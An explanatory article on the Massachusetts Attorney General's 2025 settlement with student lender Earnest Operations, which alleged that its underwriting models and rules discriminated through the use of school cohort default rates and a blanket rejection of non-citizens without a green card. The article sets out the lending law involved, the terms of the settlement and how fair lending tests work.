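# The Massachusetts Attorney General's 2025 settlement with Earnest Operations over AI lending models

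## The lender, the law and the form of the settlement

On 10 July 2025 Andrea Joy Campbell, the Attorney General of Massachusetts, announced a settlement with Earnest Operations LLC, which makes and refinances private student loans. Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and to change how it builds, tests and documents the models it uses in underwriting (deciding whether to approve a loan and at what price). Campbell's office alleged that one model marked applicants down for the loan-default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. It also alleged that a fixed rule rejected every non-citizen without a green card, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law. The allegations and the denial appear in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the 22-page agreement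 that closed the matter, and no court has ruled on them.

### Earnest and Navient

Earnest was founded in 2013 and began lending in 2014 with personal loans, which it stopped offering in 2020. In 2015 it added student loan refinancing, in which Earnest pays off a borrower's existing student loans and the borrower then owes Earnest instead, usually in the hope of a lower rate. In 2019 it began offering new student loans to people who still have to pay for their studies. It still offers both student products. The settlement lists Earnest's address in Oakland, California. Campbell's office called the company "Delaware-based" in its press release, but Earnest is only legally registered there.

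For most of this period Earnest has belonged to Navient, a much larger company that manages and services student loans. Navient (2017) announced on 3 November 2017 that it had completed the purchase. It had agreed the month before to pay $155 million in cash, and it expected Earnest to make nearly $1 billion in refinancing loans that year. The founders, Louis Beryl and Ben Hutchinson, were to stay on and run Earnest as a separate brand. S&P Global's *No Losers In Navient's Earnest Entrance Into Student Loan Refinancing* (2017) identifies the company Navient bought as Earnest Operations LLC, the same legal entity that settled eight years later. Some of the alleged conduct came before the purchase, and some continued for years after it. The settlement does not name Navient, but the Attorney General's release of claims extends to Earnest's parent corporations and owners.

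### From a consumer law to a lending law

Campbell's office brought its allegations under Chapter 93A, the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts in trade. The statute is general, covering car repairs as well as loans, and applying it to a variable in a credit model takes a few steps.

The statute does not define "unfair" or "deceptive". According to MCLE's *Ch. 93A Rights and Remedies* (2022), a guide for practising lawyers, Massachusetts courts take guidance from how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the federal courts interpret the matching ban in federal law, but need not follow those interpretations. The Attorney General may write regulations that interpret the act.

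Under one of those regulations, section 3.16 of the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *940 CMR 3.00*, an act violates Chapter 93A if it violates the federal Consumer Credit Protection Act or another federal consumer protection statute within Chapter 93A's purview. The same section covers violations of state and local laws that protect the public's health, safety or welfare. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending, is Title VII of the Consumer Credit Protection Act (BankersOnline, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*). A lender that breaches ECOA can therefore also breach Massachusetts law, and the Attorney General can pursue the breach without bringing a federal claim.

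Courts do not apply this regulation mechanically. In *Klairmont*, a wrongful-death case over a bar's defective stairway, the state's highest court cautioned that very few building-code violations will also violate Chapter 93A. Sugarman Rogers' *Massachusetts Court Rules on Regulatory Violations and Chapter 93A* suggests that this clarification may prove the most important part of the decision. The case concerned the regulation's clause on health and safety laws, and a credit statute is much more central to consumer protection than a building code. Still, Earnest could have argued that a breach of ECOA does not by itself establish a Chapter 93A violation.

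Campbell's office did not cite section 3.16 in its allegations, so how far it meant to rely on the regulation can only be inferred. It alleged that Earnest violated ECOA, and "thereby" Chapter 93A, through the college default rate, the immigration rule and the notices to rejected applicants. It also alleged that each of these practices was unfair and deceptive in its own right. For the discretion that staff exercised over loans, and for the missing tests and safeguards, it alleged only unfairness or deception.

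The second argument requires no breach of federal law, but it depends more on the undefined words. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Whether discrimination meets this definition is disputed. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, a study of how consumer law applies to lending algorithms, Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) trace the argument that it does to a 2022 FTC case against Passport Automotive Group, the first to treat discrimination as an unfair practice. One commissioner dissented, arguing that the FTC Act is not an anti-discrimination statute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, added the same theory to its manual for examiners, but a federal court struck down the change in 2023. That ruling would not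 bind a Massachusetts judge, but Earnest's lawyers would probably have cited it.

State attorneys general can enforce federal law more directly than Campbell's office did. A federal statute, printed in Counsel Stack's *Preservation of enforcement powers of States*, lets them sue to enforce the federal Consumer Financial Protection Act. In 2022 the CFPB said states could also enforce 18 other consumer statutes this way, because the act forbids companies to violate any federal consumer financial law. A federal court in Pennsylvania accepted similar reasoning in 2024. By May 2025, weeks before the Earnest settlement, the CFPB had changed its position and asserted a narrower role for the states, according to Cooley's *Trump CFPB Asserts Narrower Role for State Enforcement of Federal Consumer Law* (2025). Cooley, a law firm, pointed out that states can also enforce federal law through state laws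 that make a federal violation a state violation too. Chapter 93A, read with section 3.16, is one of these laws.

### What ECOA and Regulation B required in July 2025

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants at any stage of their dealings because of sex, marital status, age, race, colour, national origin or religion. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. The original act of 1974 covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added the other grounds in 1976. Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board wrote and the CFPB took over in 2011, sets out lenders' detailed duties. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant must send an adverse action notice with the specific reasons.

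The protected grounds include national origin but not immigration status, though the two often go together. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.6*, a lender may consider immigration status because it may affect the chance of repayment, and refusing an applicant for not being a US citizen does not by itself count as national-origin discrimination. That left Campbell's office with the narrower claim that an automatic refusal "created a risk of a disparate outcome" by national origin.

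The phrase comes from the doctrine of disparate impact, on which much of the case depends. Disparate impact is harm that falls more heavily on a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face and lacks sufficient justification. Take a lender that refuses anyone who earns less than a fixed sum. The argument over such a rule has three steps:

1. The challenger shows that the rule produces worse outcomes for a protected group.
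2. The lender may then offer a business justification, for example records in which borrowers below the line default far more often.
3. If the justification holds, the challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative, perhaps a cap on debt relative to income, would serve the same purpose.

A disparate impact claim does not require proof that the lender intended to discriminate. Disparate treatment does require intent, meaning that the lender bases its decision on race or another protected trait, or deliberately uses something else as a stand-in for it. A lender that picks a variable because it seems to predict default, with no thought of race, has not committed disparate treatment but may still lose a disparate impact case.

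The first and third steps are loosely defined. Gillis and colleagues note that the joint federal policy statement on lending discrimination sets no minimum size for the disparity at the first step. At the third, some regulators and courts have asked for an alternative that is "equally effective", others for one that is "approximately equally effective", and others only for one that serves the same purpose. So lenders use rules of thumb. Some accept an alternative model if its accuracy is within one or two percentage points of the existing model's, and others if it outperforms the version they used before.

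Unlike disparate impact, unfairness under consumer law has no separate step for a business justification or for alternatives, and only weighs harm against benefit. Gillis and colleagues applied both tests to candidate models built on three standard datasets, and each test accepted some models that the other rejected. Their version of disparate impact capped the accuracy a lender could be asked to give up, while their version of unfairness had no cap and accepted a large loss of accuracy if the gap between groups shrank enough. These results depend on how the researchers turned loose legal language into formulas, as they acknowledge. They are still a reason to consider Massachusetts's allegations of disparate impact and unfairness separately, since a model could pass one test and fail the other.

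ECOA does not mention disparate impact. The doctrine came from employment law, where the Supreme Court adopted it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments to ECOA endorsed the same approach for credit, and the Federal Reserve Board relied on that legislative history when it wrote an "effects test" into its regulations in 1977. The test was still in the regulations in July 2025. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the commentary at that time warned that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged under the test. Campbell's office alleged much the same problem with the college default rate.

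The legal basis for disparate impact claims under ECOA was uncertain despite fifty years of regulation. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows such claims. Gillis and colleagues report that lower courts have allowed them, and in 2012 the CFPB endorsed a statement by other federal agencies that the courts recognised this way of proving discrimination under ECOA. In April 2025 an executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. When Earnest settled, the federal rule that supported disparate impact claims was still in force, but the federal government opposed them. By November 2025 the CFPB was maintaining that no court had specifically ruled on whether ECOA allows them, and in July 2026, a year after the settlement, it removed the effects test from Regulation B.

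### A settlement in place of a lawsuit

The agreement with Earnest is an assurance of discontinuance, a form of settlement provided for in Chapter 93A. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Assurance of discontinuance of unlawful method or practice*, an attorney general who has grounds to sue may instead accept a company's written promise to stop a practice. The promise is filed with the Superior Court of Suffolk County, which covers Boston. The office investigated Earnest's underwriting and its targeted advertising, but made no allegation about the targeting. It then accepted the company's promises "in lieu of litigation", citing Earnest's cooperation. Because there was no trial, no court tested the evidence or made findings of fact or law. Earnest said it signed to avoid the uncertainty of litigation and to resolve the investigation, and it admitted nothing.

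An assurance has more force than an ordinary contract. If Earnest breaks it, evidence of the breach is prima facie evidence of a Chapter 93A violation in any later case the Attorney General brings, enough to prove the violation unless Earnest rebuts it. The Superior Court can still enforce or modify the terms. The statute also lets the Attorney General reopen a closed matter at any time in the public interest, but her office released its civil claims over the alleged past conduct, which presumably leaves little to reopen. Private borrowers and other government bodies are not party to that release and keep any claims they have.

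The ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) wrongly reported on 1 August that the Attorney General "sued Earnest for violating the Consumer Protection Act"; the assurance took the place of a suit. The Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog of the law firm Ballard Spahr, had described the arrangement correctly two weeks earlier and included Earnest's denial and its reason for settling. The press release from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), mostly describes what the office "alleged", but its headline refers to "unlawful practices" and Campbell's statement to "Earnest's failure to comply" with the law, as if these were established facts. The release does not mention that Earnest denied the allegations.

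## How Earnest decided on loans and what the Attorney General alleged

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, an application to Earnest generally went through three automated stages. The first two, "prescreen decline" and "quick decline", used knockout rules, which automatically reject any applicant who fails them. Prescreen decline applied basic conditions before the applicant had submitted a full application, and quick decline applied further ones. Applicants who passed both went on to "risk score", where Earnest's models produced a score and recommended approval or rejection and, for approved loans, an interest rate. Until 2018, staff could overrule the recommendation.

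The allegations concern different points in this process, and some of the practices had ended years before the settlement.

| Alleged practice | Where it arose | Period | Paragraphs of the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rejection of non-citizens without a green card | Prescreen decline | Until 30 June 2023 | 45–50 |
| Cohort default rate in the refinancing score | Model score | Until 13 September 2017 | 36–44 |
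| Staff overriding the models | After the score | Until 2018 | 28–35 |
| Wrong or vague reasons in adverse action notices | After a rejection | No dates given | 51–55 |
| No fair lending tests, missing certifications | Whole process | No dates given | 56–63 |

### The immigration rule

Until 30 June 2023, Earnest rejected every applicant who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident (green-card holder). It applied this rule at prescreen, without assessing whether the applicant could repay. Earnest rejected Massachusetts applicants this way for refinancing, new student loans and personal loans.

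Campbell's office alleged only a "risk" of a disparate outcome by national origin, while it alleged that the college default rate had an actual disparate impact. The office might easily have found proof of an actual disparity by national origin, since nearly everyone the rule excluded must have been born abroad. But Earnest could have answered that it treated a Canadian and a Nigerian on the same visa alike.

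Regulation B also gave Earnest some support. It lets lenders consider immigration status and any other information they need to determine their rights and remedies over repayment. Immigration status can affect repayment because a borrower who has to leave the country may lose the salary that pays the loan, and collecting a debt abroad is difficult. But the regulation also forbids lenders from using any information to discriminate on a prohibited ground. The parties could have argued over whether a lender "considers" immigration status when it rejects an applicant on that basis without looking at anything else.

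Federal guidance on this point has changed since Earnest dropped the rule. In October 2023 the CFPB and the Justice Department warned in a joint statement that a blanket policy towards certain groups of non-citizens might violate ECOA, unless the lender strictly needed it to judge repayment or meet legal obligations. Earnest's rule closely fits that description. The statement was not binding, but it was still in place when Earnest settled, and the agencies withdrew it on 12 January 2026. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawal of Joint Statement on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026), they did so because neither ECOA nor Regulation B limits the consideration of immigration status as such, and because a person's status may carry risks that ordinary financial checks miss. The withdrawal did not change applicants' rights under ECOA, and America's Credit Unions noted in *CFPB withdraws 2023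 statement on creditor consideration of immigration status* that it does not affect state requirements.

In June 2026 the CFPB (2026) went further and told lenders that they may have to consider immigration status, especially where removal from the country could disrupt a borrower's income. The law firm Orrick explained in *CFPB issues statement on ability-to-repay rules and immigration status* (2026) that this applies to mortgages and certain open-end credit, such as credit cards, so it does not govern student loans like Earnest's. Lenders that are covered still have to work out how to weigh immigration status without breaking federal or state bans on national-origin discrimination. The Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's immigration status guidance creates a compliance catch-22 for creditors* (2026) treats this problem as possibly unprecedented. A lender with Earnest's old rule would have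 a stronger federal defence today than in July 2025, but that would not settle whether an automatic refusal is unfair under Chapter 93A.

### A school's default rate in an applicant's score

Earnest first automated its refinancing decisions with a scorecard model, a formula that gives points for facts about an applicant and adds them into one score. People at Earnest chose the facts and their weights, which they hypothesized would predict default. Applicants with higher scores got better interest rates. Until 13 September 2017, one of the facts was the cohort default rate of the applicant's school. This rate, published by the US Department of Education, is the share of a school's federal student-loan borrowers who default within a set period after they start repaying, currently three years.

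Suppose two graduates have the same income, credit history and debts, and a lender approves anyone who scores 80 points or more. The numbers are invented because Earnest's real weights are not public.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Points for income, credit history and debts | 78 | 78 |
| Cohort default rate of the school | 3% | 12% |
| Points for the school | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 88 | 78 |
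| Decision | Approved | Rejected |

B loses ten points because other people who went to her school missed payments, even though she may never have missed one. If the pass mark were 75, the lender would approve both applicants but charge B more.

The alleged disparity comes from where people study, not from any use of race in the calculation. In the 2008–09 academic year, about 41% of Black students and 37% of Hispanic students attended schools with a cohort default rate of 10% or more, compared with 26% of White students, according to *Private Student Loans* (2012) by the CFPB and US Department of Education. A lender that deducts points for default rates at that level will tend to deduct them from Black and Hispanic applicants more often, unless its applicants differ a lot from students in general. Campbell's office alleged that this happened at Earnest, in both approval rates and loan terms.

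The settlement gives no figures to support the allegation, such as approval rates, the size of the gap between groups or the number of people affected. It also doesn't explain how the office knew applicants' race. Federal law generally forbids lenders to record race outside mortgage lending, so investigators often infer it from an applicant's address. The CFPB and US Department of Education warned that this can be misleading for student loans, because students may apply from a dormitory or a temporary flat. The problem is probably smaller in refinancing, where most applicants have left college.

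Earnest had an arguable reason for using the variable. The federal government judges schools by their default rates partly because it assumes that a good school gives its students the skills to repay their loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cohort Default Rates and HEA Title IV Eligibility* (2023). If that is right, a school's default rate should help predict whether its students will repay. Private lenders also had a particular need for such information, because full-time students often have no income and little credit history.

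This second reason is much weaker for refinancing. Someone who refinances a student loan usually has a job and a repayment record, which the lender can check directly. High default rates also come mostly from students who leave without a degree, as the Justice Department argued in a similar case against SouthEast Bank, a Tennessee lender. So the rate could predict default quite well across all students but add little about a graduate whose income the lender already knows. Neither side has published a test of whether it improved Earnest's predictions. Campbell's office alleged only that Earnest had no firm procedures for checking whether the variable predicted default, not that it failed to do so. Even a variable that predicts default can fail the disparate impact test if a less discriminatory alternative exists.

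### Earlier disputes over the same variable

The office alleged that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its use of the variable was unfair or deceptive. Federal agencies had given lenders some warning before Earnest began refinancing in 2015.

For their 2012 report, the CFPB and US Department of Education asked nine major lenders how they used cohort default rates. Most set a cut-off, commonly 6% to 8% after the 2008 financial crisis, and refused all students from schools above it. A few put the rate into a custom scorecard that decided both approval and price, much as Earnest later did. Congress had designed the rate to cut off federal aid to schools where very large shares of borrowers default, and only five schools lost eligibility on the 2009 rates. The agencies concluded that general reliance on the rate for cut-offs "may raise a threshold fair lending concern" and that lenders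 needed evidence of a legitimate business need. They did not call the practice illegal and acknowledged having no data on individual applications.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) determined in an examination that some of Sallie Mae Bank's models for pricing private student loans violated ECOA, and the bank stopped using a cohort default rate at the FDIC's request. In 2014, the FDIC's *Consent Order, Order for Restitution, and Order to Pay Civil Money Penalty* barred the bank from using the rate again in either pricing or underwriting. The bank neither admitted nor denied any violation. Only one paragraph of the 30-page order covers this matter. The rest mostly concerns late fees and the treatment of military borrowers, and the restitution went to borrowers harmed in those ways.

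The order also names Navient Solutions, the bank's main service provider and a subsidiary of Navient, which later bought Earnest. The purchase closed about two months after Earnest dropped the variable, but the settlement does not link the two events.

*United States of America v. SouthEast Bank* (2025), a complaint the Justice Department filed on 18 January 2025, provides figures that the Earnest settlement lacks. The government alleged that from December 2015 to April 2021 the bank refused to refinance loans for graduates of any school whose cohort default rate exceeded the national average. In the period the government analysed, which began in late 2016, Black bachelor's graduates were between 3.1 and 4.3 times as likely as other graduates to come from an excluded school. Among schools that met the bank's other criteria, the policy excluded 74% to 84% of majority-Black schools and 17%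 to 21% of the rest. Because the national average changed each year, a 2016 graduate of Tuskegee University, a historically Black university in Alabama, could apply only from October 2017 to September 2018.

These ratios cannot replace the missing Massachusetts figures. SouthEast used a hard cut-off, whereas a strong applicant to Earnest could make up for a bad school score. The government also used national data on graduates rather than loan applications. It found a clear disparity for Hispanic people with doctorates but almost none for Hispanic bachelor's graduates, who were between 0.8 and 1.2 times as likely as others to face exclusion. Campbell's office alleged that Earnest penalised Hispanic as well as Black applicants, and would have needed evidence from Earnest's own applicants to show it.

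The complaint offers more useful evidence on whether lenders need the variable. SouthEast dropped its policy in April 2021 without replacing it. More than 690 people from schools it would previously have excluded then applied to refinance over $42 million in loans. The Justice Department also alleged that other refinancing lenders did not use such cut-offs. Earnest continued to refinance loans without the variable after September 2017. This makes it harder to argue that the business depended on the variable, though a lender may predict default less accurately without it. SouthEast also turned away applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, which the government described but did not challenge as discrimination.

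When it filed the case, the Justice Department announced that SouthEast had agreed to spend $1.5 million. Orrick (2025) reported that $1.3 million of this was to compensate people the policy had affected, and that the bank denied the allegations. The agreement needed a judge's approval and never got it. On 10 April 2025 the government, now under the Trump administration, dropped the case, *United States v. SouthEast Bank*, and the bank withdrew from the deal, according to Gibson (2026). Three months later Massachusetts settled with Earnest over the same variable. No court in any of the three cases ruled on whether using the variable was legal.

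### Staff discretion and the model that copied it

Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. But Campbell's office alleged that until 2018, ordinary underwriters could override the models on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no written guidance on how to balance them, no written policy on when to make an exception, and no practice for recording one. They based their judgement partly on the theory that certain degrees and jobs lead to high incomes. For example, an underwriter could give someone at a top law firm better terms than the model's score allowed.

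The office alleged that some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes as a result. It cited internal messages in which staff worried about colleagues misapplying adjustments and discussed individual underwriters' biases. The office claimed that unguided discretion was itself unfair or deceptive because Earnest had no way of knowing whether it was discriminating. It did not allege that the overrides hurt any racial or ethnic group more than others, or cite ECOA on this point.

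Underwriters' discretion may also have continued to affect lending after 2018. In paragraph 58 of the settlement, the Attorney General alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, a product it launched in 2019, "in part or in whole" to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. The settlement does not explain how. One common method is to train a model on past applications and the decisions staff made on them. Such a model learns to predict what an underwriter would have decided rather than whether the borrower will repay. If underwriters had favoured graduates of prestigious schools, the model would tend to favour them too, even after the underwriters had stopped making the decisions. A lender can have an innocent reason to build a model this way, since it has no repayment data yet for a new product, but it risks turning inconsistent past decisions into a rule for every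 applicant.

### Wrong reasons and missing tests

When Earnest's employees rejected an applicant manually, they chose one to three reasons for the adverse action notice from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out some of the educational variables that the models used, which included cohort default rate, school rank and degree type. If the true reason was missing, the employee picked another. An applicant rejected because of her school might therefore be told that her income was too low, and try to fix the wrong problem.

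Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When it produced no specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had rejected the application, without being able to see how that model had reached its result. SouthEast's website had a similar but more basic fault. When graduates of excluded schools could not find their school in a menu, the system told them to select one from the list.

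The allegation about the notices is probably the most straightforward. To prove it, the office would have needed only the notices and the real grounds for rejection. It would not have had to show that the errors fell more heavily on any group, or to argue about business justifications. The settlement does not disclose how many notices were wrong.

Finally, the office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or measured how particular inputs, such as the cohort default rate, affected applicants' scores. It also alleged that Earnest never checked a sample of its underwriters' decisions for fair lending problems. Earnest's policy required that its compliance officer receive written certification that each new underwriting criterion met the company's fair lending rules, but according to the office, the officer never received one.

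The office relied on Earnest's advertising to argue that these omissions violated consumer law. Earnest had promoted its underwriting technology to Massachusetts consumers, who could reasonably expect the company to have adequate safeguards against discrimination. This is a fairly ambitious use of Chapter 93A, because it could make a lender liable for poor precautions even if nobody proves a discriminatory result. Earnest could have replied that a lender that advertises its technology isn't promising anything about internal testing.

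### Whether this was an AI case

Much of the alleged conduct involved nothing that most people would call AI, although Campbell's office announced the settlement as a case about "artificial intelligence (AI) models" and the ABA Banking Journal reported that Earnest had used "AI-based underwriting models" since 2014. The refinancing model began as a scorecard with weights people had chosen. The immigration rule was a single yes-or-no condition, the overrides were people departing from a model, and the faulty menu was a list in a database. The model for new student loans and the software that generated rejection reasons come closer to AI, but the settlement does not describe how either worked.

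Earnest's underwriting models count as AI mainly because the settlement defines an AI model broadly, as any "algorithmic program or tool" that Earnest uses for automated decision-making in underwriting. That definition covers machine learning, but also a spreadsheet that adds up points. *This Was Always the Plan but Regulators Shouldn't Accept It* (Pierce, 2026), a post for the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, cited Earnest and Sallie Mae as examples of lenders using criteria that correlate with race. On that reading, the case is part of a dispute over school-based lending that predates the current interest in AI.

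The AI label makes little difference to liability, because ECOA covers a lending decision however the lender reaches it. B in the example above loses the same ten points whether a clerk, a scorecard or a neural network deducts them. The FDIC and the Justice Department both acted against the use of cohort default rates under ordinary lending law. The broad definition matters more for Earnest's future duties, since the company cannot avoid testing a model by replacing it with a simpler one.

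The technology affects how hard a violation is to find. An investigator can read the points for a school's default rate directly from a scorecard's formula. A model that learns its own weights from many inputs might penalise the same applicants through a combination of other facts about them, even without the default rate as an input. Investigators would then have to test its decisions to discover the effect.

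## What the settlement requires Earnest to do

The settlement makes Earnest itself responsible for testing its decisions and sets requirements for governance, record-keeping and notices. It also required the company to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million within 30 days of the court filing. The Attorney General alone decides how to spend the money. She may pay it to consumers or put it into the state's general fund, a fund for local consumer aid or programmes that protect the public.

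The Attorney General is not obliged to compensate rejected applicants, and the settlement gives them no way to claim compensation. In the abandoned SouthEast Bank deal, by contrast, most of the money was to go to people the policy had affected. Compensation for Earnest applicants would have been hard to calculate because someone would have had to rescore applications from 2015 to 2017 without the cohort default rate.

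### Governance and records

Earnest must set up an internal algorithmic oversight team. Its chairperson is responsible for fair lending testing, the inventory of models and the related records. The chairperson need not be independent of the people who build the models. A separate "steward" manages the knockout rules. Anyone at Earnest must be able to report concerns about algorithmic bias to the team without reprisal.

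The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest ignored some of its earlier written policies. The new policies must therefore include ways to monitor whether staff follow them and to hold units accountable for documenting the decisions they make when developing a model.

At least once a year, Earnest has to list every underwriting model it uses or has developed, with the algorithm and data used to train it, its parameters, the dates it was in use and its test results. Earnest must make a similar entry for each knockout rule, including its thresholds. For each applicant, Earnest must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision and the price. If the applicant took the loan, Earnest must also record any missed payments or default.

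An investigator could use these records to rerun an old model without one of its variables and see which applicants' results changed. The records would also help the investigator judge whether the variable predicted default, though nobody can know whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Earnest must keep the documentation of each decision for four years, which is short given the timeline of this case. In 2021, almost four years before it settled, the same limit would have let Earnest discard the documents on its last decisions that used the cohort default rate.

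If staff still use discretion in underwriting, Earnest must train them in fair lending law, review their decisions every year and control their overrides.

### Notices and interpretable models

The settlement requires Earnest to have methods to confirm that every reason on every adverse action notice is specific and accurate. Earnest also needs "methods to ensure the use of interpretable models" in underwriting, but the settlement does not define "interpretable". A scorecard clearly qualifies, because anyone can see how many points an applicant lost for each fact. A strict reading would exclude many machine-learning models, and could restrict Earnest's use of AI more than any other term in the settlement. A looser reading might allow a complex model if other software estimates afterwards how much each input affected the result.

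Upstart, another lending company, runs a platform whose machine-learning model uses applicants' education. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax tested the model as an outside monitor. Its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) found no single input that meaningfully predicted race, but could not rule out that the model combined several inputs into a stand-in for race. The report suggested that Upstart keep considering more interpretable models, though it acknowledged that a flexible model may be easier to adjust to produce smaller disparities.

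### Banned variables and rules

The settlement bans four things:

- the cohort default rate as an input to any model or process;
- school rank as an input;
- the automatic refusal of non-citizens without a green card;
- asking applicants for access to their social media accounts.

The bans on school rank and social media go beyond the allegations. The office mentioned school rank only as an input that was missing from the menu of rejection reasons, and did not allege that it harmed any group. It made no allegation about social media. It had investigated Earnest's targeted advertising, which may explain the social media ban, but the settlement gives no reason.

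Earnest had already dropped the cohort default rate and the green-card rule, so those bans mainly stop it from bringing them back. The immigration ban is also fairly narrow. It stops Earnest from turning people away before full underwriting because they lack a green card, but not from considering immigration status in a full assessment.

The settlement still allows Earnest to use degree type. In March 2020 Earnest told five senators that this was the only educational data in the model for its main refinancing product. The model sorted degrees into 16 types and weighted them by historical unemployment rates, according to Earnest's letter in the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*. If the model still used no other educational data in 2025, the ban on school variables changed nothing for that product. Using degree type still means judging applicants partly by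 how other people with the same type of degree have fared, which could itself produce a disparity.

### How a fair lending test works

Earnest must test its models and knockout rules every year and after "trigger events" that it identifies itself. The settlement's suggested triggers are a new or updated model, a credible employee complaint, and changes in regulatory guidance or industry norms. The federal rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B on 21 July 2026, described in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), would plausibly count as a trigger event.

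In 2020, Earnest told the senators that its compliance team already used "transactional testing" to look for discrimination, including in decisions that involved human judgement. The Attorney General's Office later alleged that Earnest had done no such testing of its judgmental underwriting. The office gave no dates for the alleged failure, so the two statements may concern different years.

Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants, first with degree type as an input and then without it.

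| | With degree type | Without degree type |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 70% | 69% |
| Black applicants approved | 56% | 63% |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 71% |

Accuracy here means how often the model gives a worse score to a borrower who defaulted than to one who repaid.

The ratio in the third row is called the adverse impact ratio. The tester first checks whether chance could explain the gap, which is easily possible with 20 people in each group but almost certainly not with 1,000. Then the tester decides whether the gap is big enough to matter. Under the "four-fifths rule", borrowed from employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning, so the first model just passes. It would fail under the 0.90 threshold that Relman Colfax used for Upstart.

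When the ratio is low, the lender should look for an alternative, such as the model without degree type, and decide whether the lost point of accuracy is a reason to reject it. A low ratio does not prove a violation. Real searches are usually harder because inputs that look harmless alone can produce a disparity together, so Relman Colfax's team searched many combinations of variables and model settings.

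Interest rates require a different measure because they are not yes-or-no decisions. Relman Colfax divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary among all applicants. It treated a result above 0.30 as large enough to matter. Because underwriting includes pricing, Earnest's tests should cover both approvals and rates.

According to its own figures, Earnest approved 64.2% of refinancing applicants from schools with large minority enrolments and 73.5% of those from other schools between April 2019 and January 2020. The ratio is 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule but fails the stricter test. The figures compare types of school rather than races, and Earnest attributed the gap to applicants' incomes and credit profiles. But by then Earnest had gone more than a year without using the cohort default rate, so removing it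 had not closed the gap.

### Estimating race

Lenders like Earnest generally may not record applicants' race, so they have to estimate it before calculating these ratios. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses an applicant's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. Relman Colfax counted someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White as half a person in each group. Other testers assign a person to a group only if the probability passes a cut-off such as 80%. Relman Colfax did not test for disparities affecting Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

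These errors can hide discrimination. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that such estimates may significantly understate racial disparities.

### Equal approval rates or equal treatment at equal risk

Even with perfect data on race, the ratio of approval rates can mislead. One group may have a lower approval rate because its members are, on average, more likely to default. Coots and colleagues therefore looked at profit in an audit of about 80,000 personal loans that a large online lending platform made in 2019. If a lender prices every loan correctly for its risk, it should earn similar returns from each group. A group that brings in unusually high returns is probably paying too much.

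Loans to Black borrowers earned the platform 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. This suggests that Black borrowers paid less than their risk warranted. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same inputs and found that it underestimated how often Black borrowers would default. Adding race to the model corrected the error, but would also have cut the approval rate for Black applicants by three percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Lenders may not use race this way, but the exercise shows that treating applicants of equal risk equally can lower the ratio that fair lending tests are meant to raise.

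The study covers only one company's personal loans, not student loans, and its profit-based test cannot detect people whom a lender wrongly rejected. Relman Colfax also had a reason to compare approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness. Ordinary credit criteria can themselves cause disparities, and a tester who adjusts for them assumes that no fairer criteria exist. So the approval-rate ratio is useful for deciding when to search for a better model, and the profit test is useful for checking whether borrowers pay a fair price.

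### What the settlement leaves undefined

The settlement does not require any particular one of these tests. It defines fair lending testing to include the reports, documentation and results, but does not specify what a test must measure, what threshold to apply or how to estimate race. The phrase "disparate impact" appears in the allegations but not in Earnest's promises, which refer to compliance with anti-discrimination, consumer protection and fair lending laws.

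Earnest's governance must also reflect "applicable guidance and best practices" for AI, but the settlement does not identify any. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) lists the required policies, inventories and testing among the usual elements of good AI governance, but that list does not specify how a lender should test.

The settlement does not explicitly require Earnest to search for less discriminatory models, which is probably its most important omission. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had directed some credit card lenders to search for such models after finding disparities, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025). The settlement does require Earnest to "test, monitor, train, retrain, or otherwise modify" its models to comply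 with the law. If the law requires a lender to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, this wording may imply a duty to look for one, but Earnest could dispute that.

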